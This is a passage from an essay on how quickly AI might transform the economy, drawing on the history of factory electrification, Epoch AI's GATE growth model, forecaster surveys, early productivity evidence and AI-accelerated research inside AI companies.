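The first manufacturers to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This helped when power had to come from a distant river, but work inside the mill went on much as before. Later, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor, and then gave each machine one. Factories no longer needed long shafts, and managers could arrange the machines to suit the work.

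Output per hour of work in manufacturing grew 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterward. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half by 1929. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration after World War I to a new kind of factory designed around electric power.

Electricity took about 37 years to become the main source of power, and the large productivity gains came only around the end of that period. If generative AI followed the same schedule from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would reach a comparable point around 2059.

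There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electric power did. Factories were slow to electrify partly because many owners had steam engines that still worked, and because power companies had to build generating stations and lines. An office worker can use a language model on a computer the employer already owns. David (1990), who compared computers with electrification, noted that computers had spread faster than electric motors did at the same stage, but he also cited an estimate that only 10% of the world's businesses used computers two decades after the first microprocessor.

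Electrification is also evidence only about a technology's economic effects. Engineers had good electric motors decades before most factories used them well. If AI follows the same pattern, AGI could exist in a laboratory for decades before it transformed the economy.

### What AI may have to learn from use

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption would delay AGI itself, because AI can learn some abilities only from use in the real world. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with two systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. In 2025, after about 20 years of development, Waymo's self-driving cars still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow, because the developers had to test each improvement on real roads.

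Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Much of what workers know is not online. Some of it is secret, and some has never been written down, such as how a particular office handles a difficult client. New knowledge about people can take even longer to acquire, because it may require drug trials or experiments with economic policy, and society limits how quickly anyone can run those.

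The resulting delay depends on how long each round of use and improvement takes. Suppose AGI needs five more rounds. In software, a developer might release a product, study its failures and improve it within six months, so five rounds would take two and a half years. If safety tests and approvals made each round last four years, five rounds would take 20 years.

Few people would require AI to be licensed as a surgeon before calling it AGI, so the slowest fields may not matter. Developers can also replace some real experience with simulations. But a definition such as LEAP's covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many in which feedback takes months and employers are reluctant to let an unproven system practice.

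### A model of investment, automation and growth

Deployment could also cause AGI by paying for it. Epoch AI's 2025 economic model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), represents this as a loop. Investors spend part of the world's output on chips and on research into better hardware and algorithms. This increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Some of the chips train new models, and the rest run AI that works alongside people. Output rises, which leaves more to invest.

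GATE assumes that investors look ahead and spend as much as future output justifies, and that expanding too quickly adds costs. Investment can therefore rise well before AI has automated much work. In the current boom, companies are similarly borrowing to build data centers that they expect future customers to pay for.

Early in the process, tasks that only people can do hold back growth. A simplified formula, which assumes unlimited machine labor on the automated tasks, shows how much:

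maximum gain in output = (1 / (1 − f))^(1 / (1 − σ))

In this formula, f is the share of tasks that machines do, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. GATE assumes that tasks depend on one another, which puts σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5, automating half of all tasks could raise output fourfold, and automating 90% could raise it a hundredfold.

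If machines do every task, human labor no longer limits output. People can then expand the economy by building more machines, at a rate that depends on how much they reinvest. Suppose each dollar of equipment produces 80 cents of output a year, owners reinvest half of that, and 20 cents' worth of the equipment wears out. The economy would grow by 20% a year (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2). A forecast of rapid growth therefore depends most on the assumption that enough effective compute will automate all tasks, or very nearly all. If a few essential tasks always needed people, growth would eventually slow.

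GATE's basic version also assumes that businesses start using AI for a task as soon as it can do the task and there are chips to run it. If AI could do 90% of tasks but businesses had given it only 20%, the formula's maximum gain at σ = 0.5 would fall from a hundredfold to about 1.6-fold. There would then be far less output to invest in the compute needed to automate the remaining tasks, so slow deployment would delay the technology as well as its economic effects.

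### What economists expect from very capable AI

Economists generally expect much slower growth than GATE's loop can produce. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to forecast the US economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public took part between October 2025 and February 2026.

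In the rapid scenario, which resembles LEAP's, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Each ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios described capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of integrating AI could delay the use of AI.

Even in this scenario, economists forecast annual GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050. Experts across the groups forecast around 4%, far below the 15% that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used to define transformative AI. They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or about 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

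The median respondent in every group forecast growth of 2.5% a year when not told how fast AI would progress, compared with the 2% typical of official and private medium-term forecasts. Many economists still expected capable AI, and on average they gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. Their reasons for expecting modest effects included slow adoption, an aging population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

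Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about the economy in the long run more because they expected different effects from very capable AI than because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. For example, suppose two economists agree that growth will be 2% without rapid AI progress and 4% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. If they instead agree on a 30% chance and still expect 2% growth without rapid progress, but expect 3% and 8% with it, their forecasts are 2.3% and 3.8%, a gap of 1.5 points.

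The survey ended before most of AI's progress in 2026, so its probabilities for the scenarios may be too cautious. This matters less for the rapid scenario's growth forecasts, which already assume extremely capable AI. A more serious problem is that respondents may not have fully imagined a world in which machines could do most work as cheaply as people. Some may have pictured a better version of the AI they were already using.

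Some evidence suggests that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the forecast's technical predictions eerily accurate, but write that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that Kokotajlo has conceded this.

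### Use and productivity so far

Counting users can make AI seem more widespread at work than it is. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours involved it, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Both ends of the range imply that people got about 25% more done in each hour they used AI. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of all work hours to raise productivity by 10%.

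Those figures are more than two years old. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026 shows that use has grown enormously, although this is only about a sixth of 1% of what the world pays for labor. The comparison understates AI's importance, since AI is presumably worth more to customers than they pay for it, and other companies sell it too. Profits from using AI have been slower to appear. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 37% of 1,719 respondents said AI had contributed to their operating profits. Such answers are weak evidence, because companies rarely know what their profits would have been without AI.

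In March 2026, AI's effect on the overall economy was still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, according to the evidence Karger and colleagues reviewed. In GATE's terms, the output from automated tasks was not yet clearly visible.

The evidence on whether AI has reduced employment is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused at least part of the decline.

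Forecasts of the productivity gains from AI like today's differ greatly. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while the OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points. Over ten years, those rates would add up to between 0.7% and about 14%. The two estimates use different measures of productivity, but this explains little of the difference. Both estimates depend mainly on how many tasks AI can do profitably and how quickly businesses adopt it.

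*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The dynamo, or electric generator, had longer-lasting effects because it led to many further inventions. The microscope helped scientists make discoveries. If AI resembles the microscope, it could speed up research while most of the economy makes little use of it.

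### Progress inside AI companies

AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for other industries to adopt them. They have the chips and the engineers, and they need little permission from anyone else. METR estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Seven months earlier, Karger and colleagues had described AI's effect on the whole economy as hard to detect, so that much acceleration apparently did not require AI to transform other industries first.

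Research labs still need outside money to buy chips, and Anthropic spends too much on computing and infrastructure to continue for long without customers or investors who expect customers. However, these customers do not have to come from every part of the economy. A few industries that spend heavily on AI, such as software and finance, could fund the research while hospitals and schools changed very little.

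Whether AI needs experience outside the laboratory is harder to judge. *Lab vs. Life* presents the argument that AI trained to write code very well might acquire general skills, such as planning, that would help it learn other work with little feedback. If so, a developer could do most of the training in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, expect progress in many fields to depend on lessons from each round of deployment.

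In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, which will test whether AI can automate AI research. They take the possibility seriously, but in their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The rejections are evidence against full automation at the time, but they are compatible with METR's finding, because people still directed the research at Anthropic.

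Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written in 2025 that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many limits on its effects lie outside the technology. Someone who defines AGI as a capability can accept this and still expect AGI within a few years. On that definition, the argument about self-improvement is a forecast of what happens after AGI, and only the argument about learning from use is a reason to expect AGI later.

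### Whether capable AI would spread faster

Very capable AI might also speed up its own adoption. Factories had to change to suit the electric motor, but an AI system could adapt to an office as a new employee does, by reading its documents and using its existing software. Businesses that adopted AI early could also take customers from those that waited. *Lab vs. Life* compares these early adopters with Uber, which expanded by disregarding taxi laws.

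*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to the essay, makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's first effects may be gradual but argues that this does not make it a normal technology. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that rely only on how slowly AI has spread so far. Today's systems help with parts of jobs, and businesses might respond very differently to one that could do a whole job for less than a salary.

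The small share of work hours that AI assists is also little help in predicting the future without a growth rate. If that share doubled every year from August 2024, it would reach half of all work hours between mid-2028 and early 2031. But if AI raised productivity by 25% in each assisted hour, total productivity would rise by only 12.5%. To transform the economy, AI would have to spread quickly and raise productivity much more in each assisted hour.

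Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns will limit adoption no matter how attractive AI becomes. Companies can be sued for its mistakes, customers may not trust it, and governments can regulate it. These limits are strongest in fields such as medicine and much weaker in others, such as advertising and software, so AI is likely to transform some industries years before others.

AI might design new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles and people who treat them as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing and whether regulators could change how they approve drugs. If trials and approval take eight years, cutting design time from two years to a week gets a drug to patients about two years sooner, while halving the time for trials and approval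 gets it to them four years sooner.
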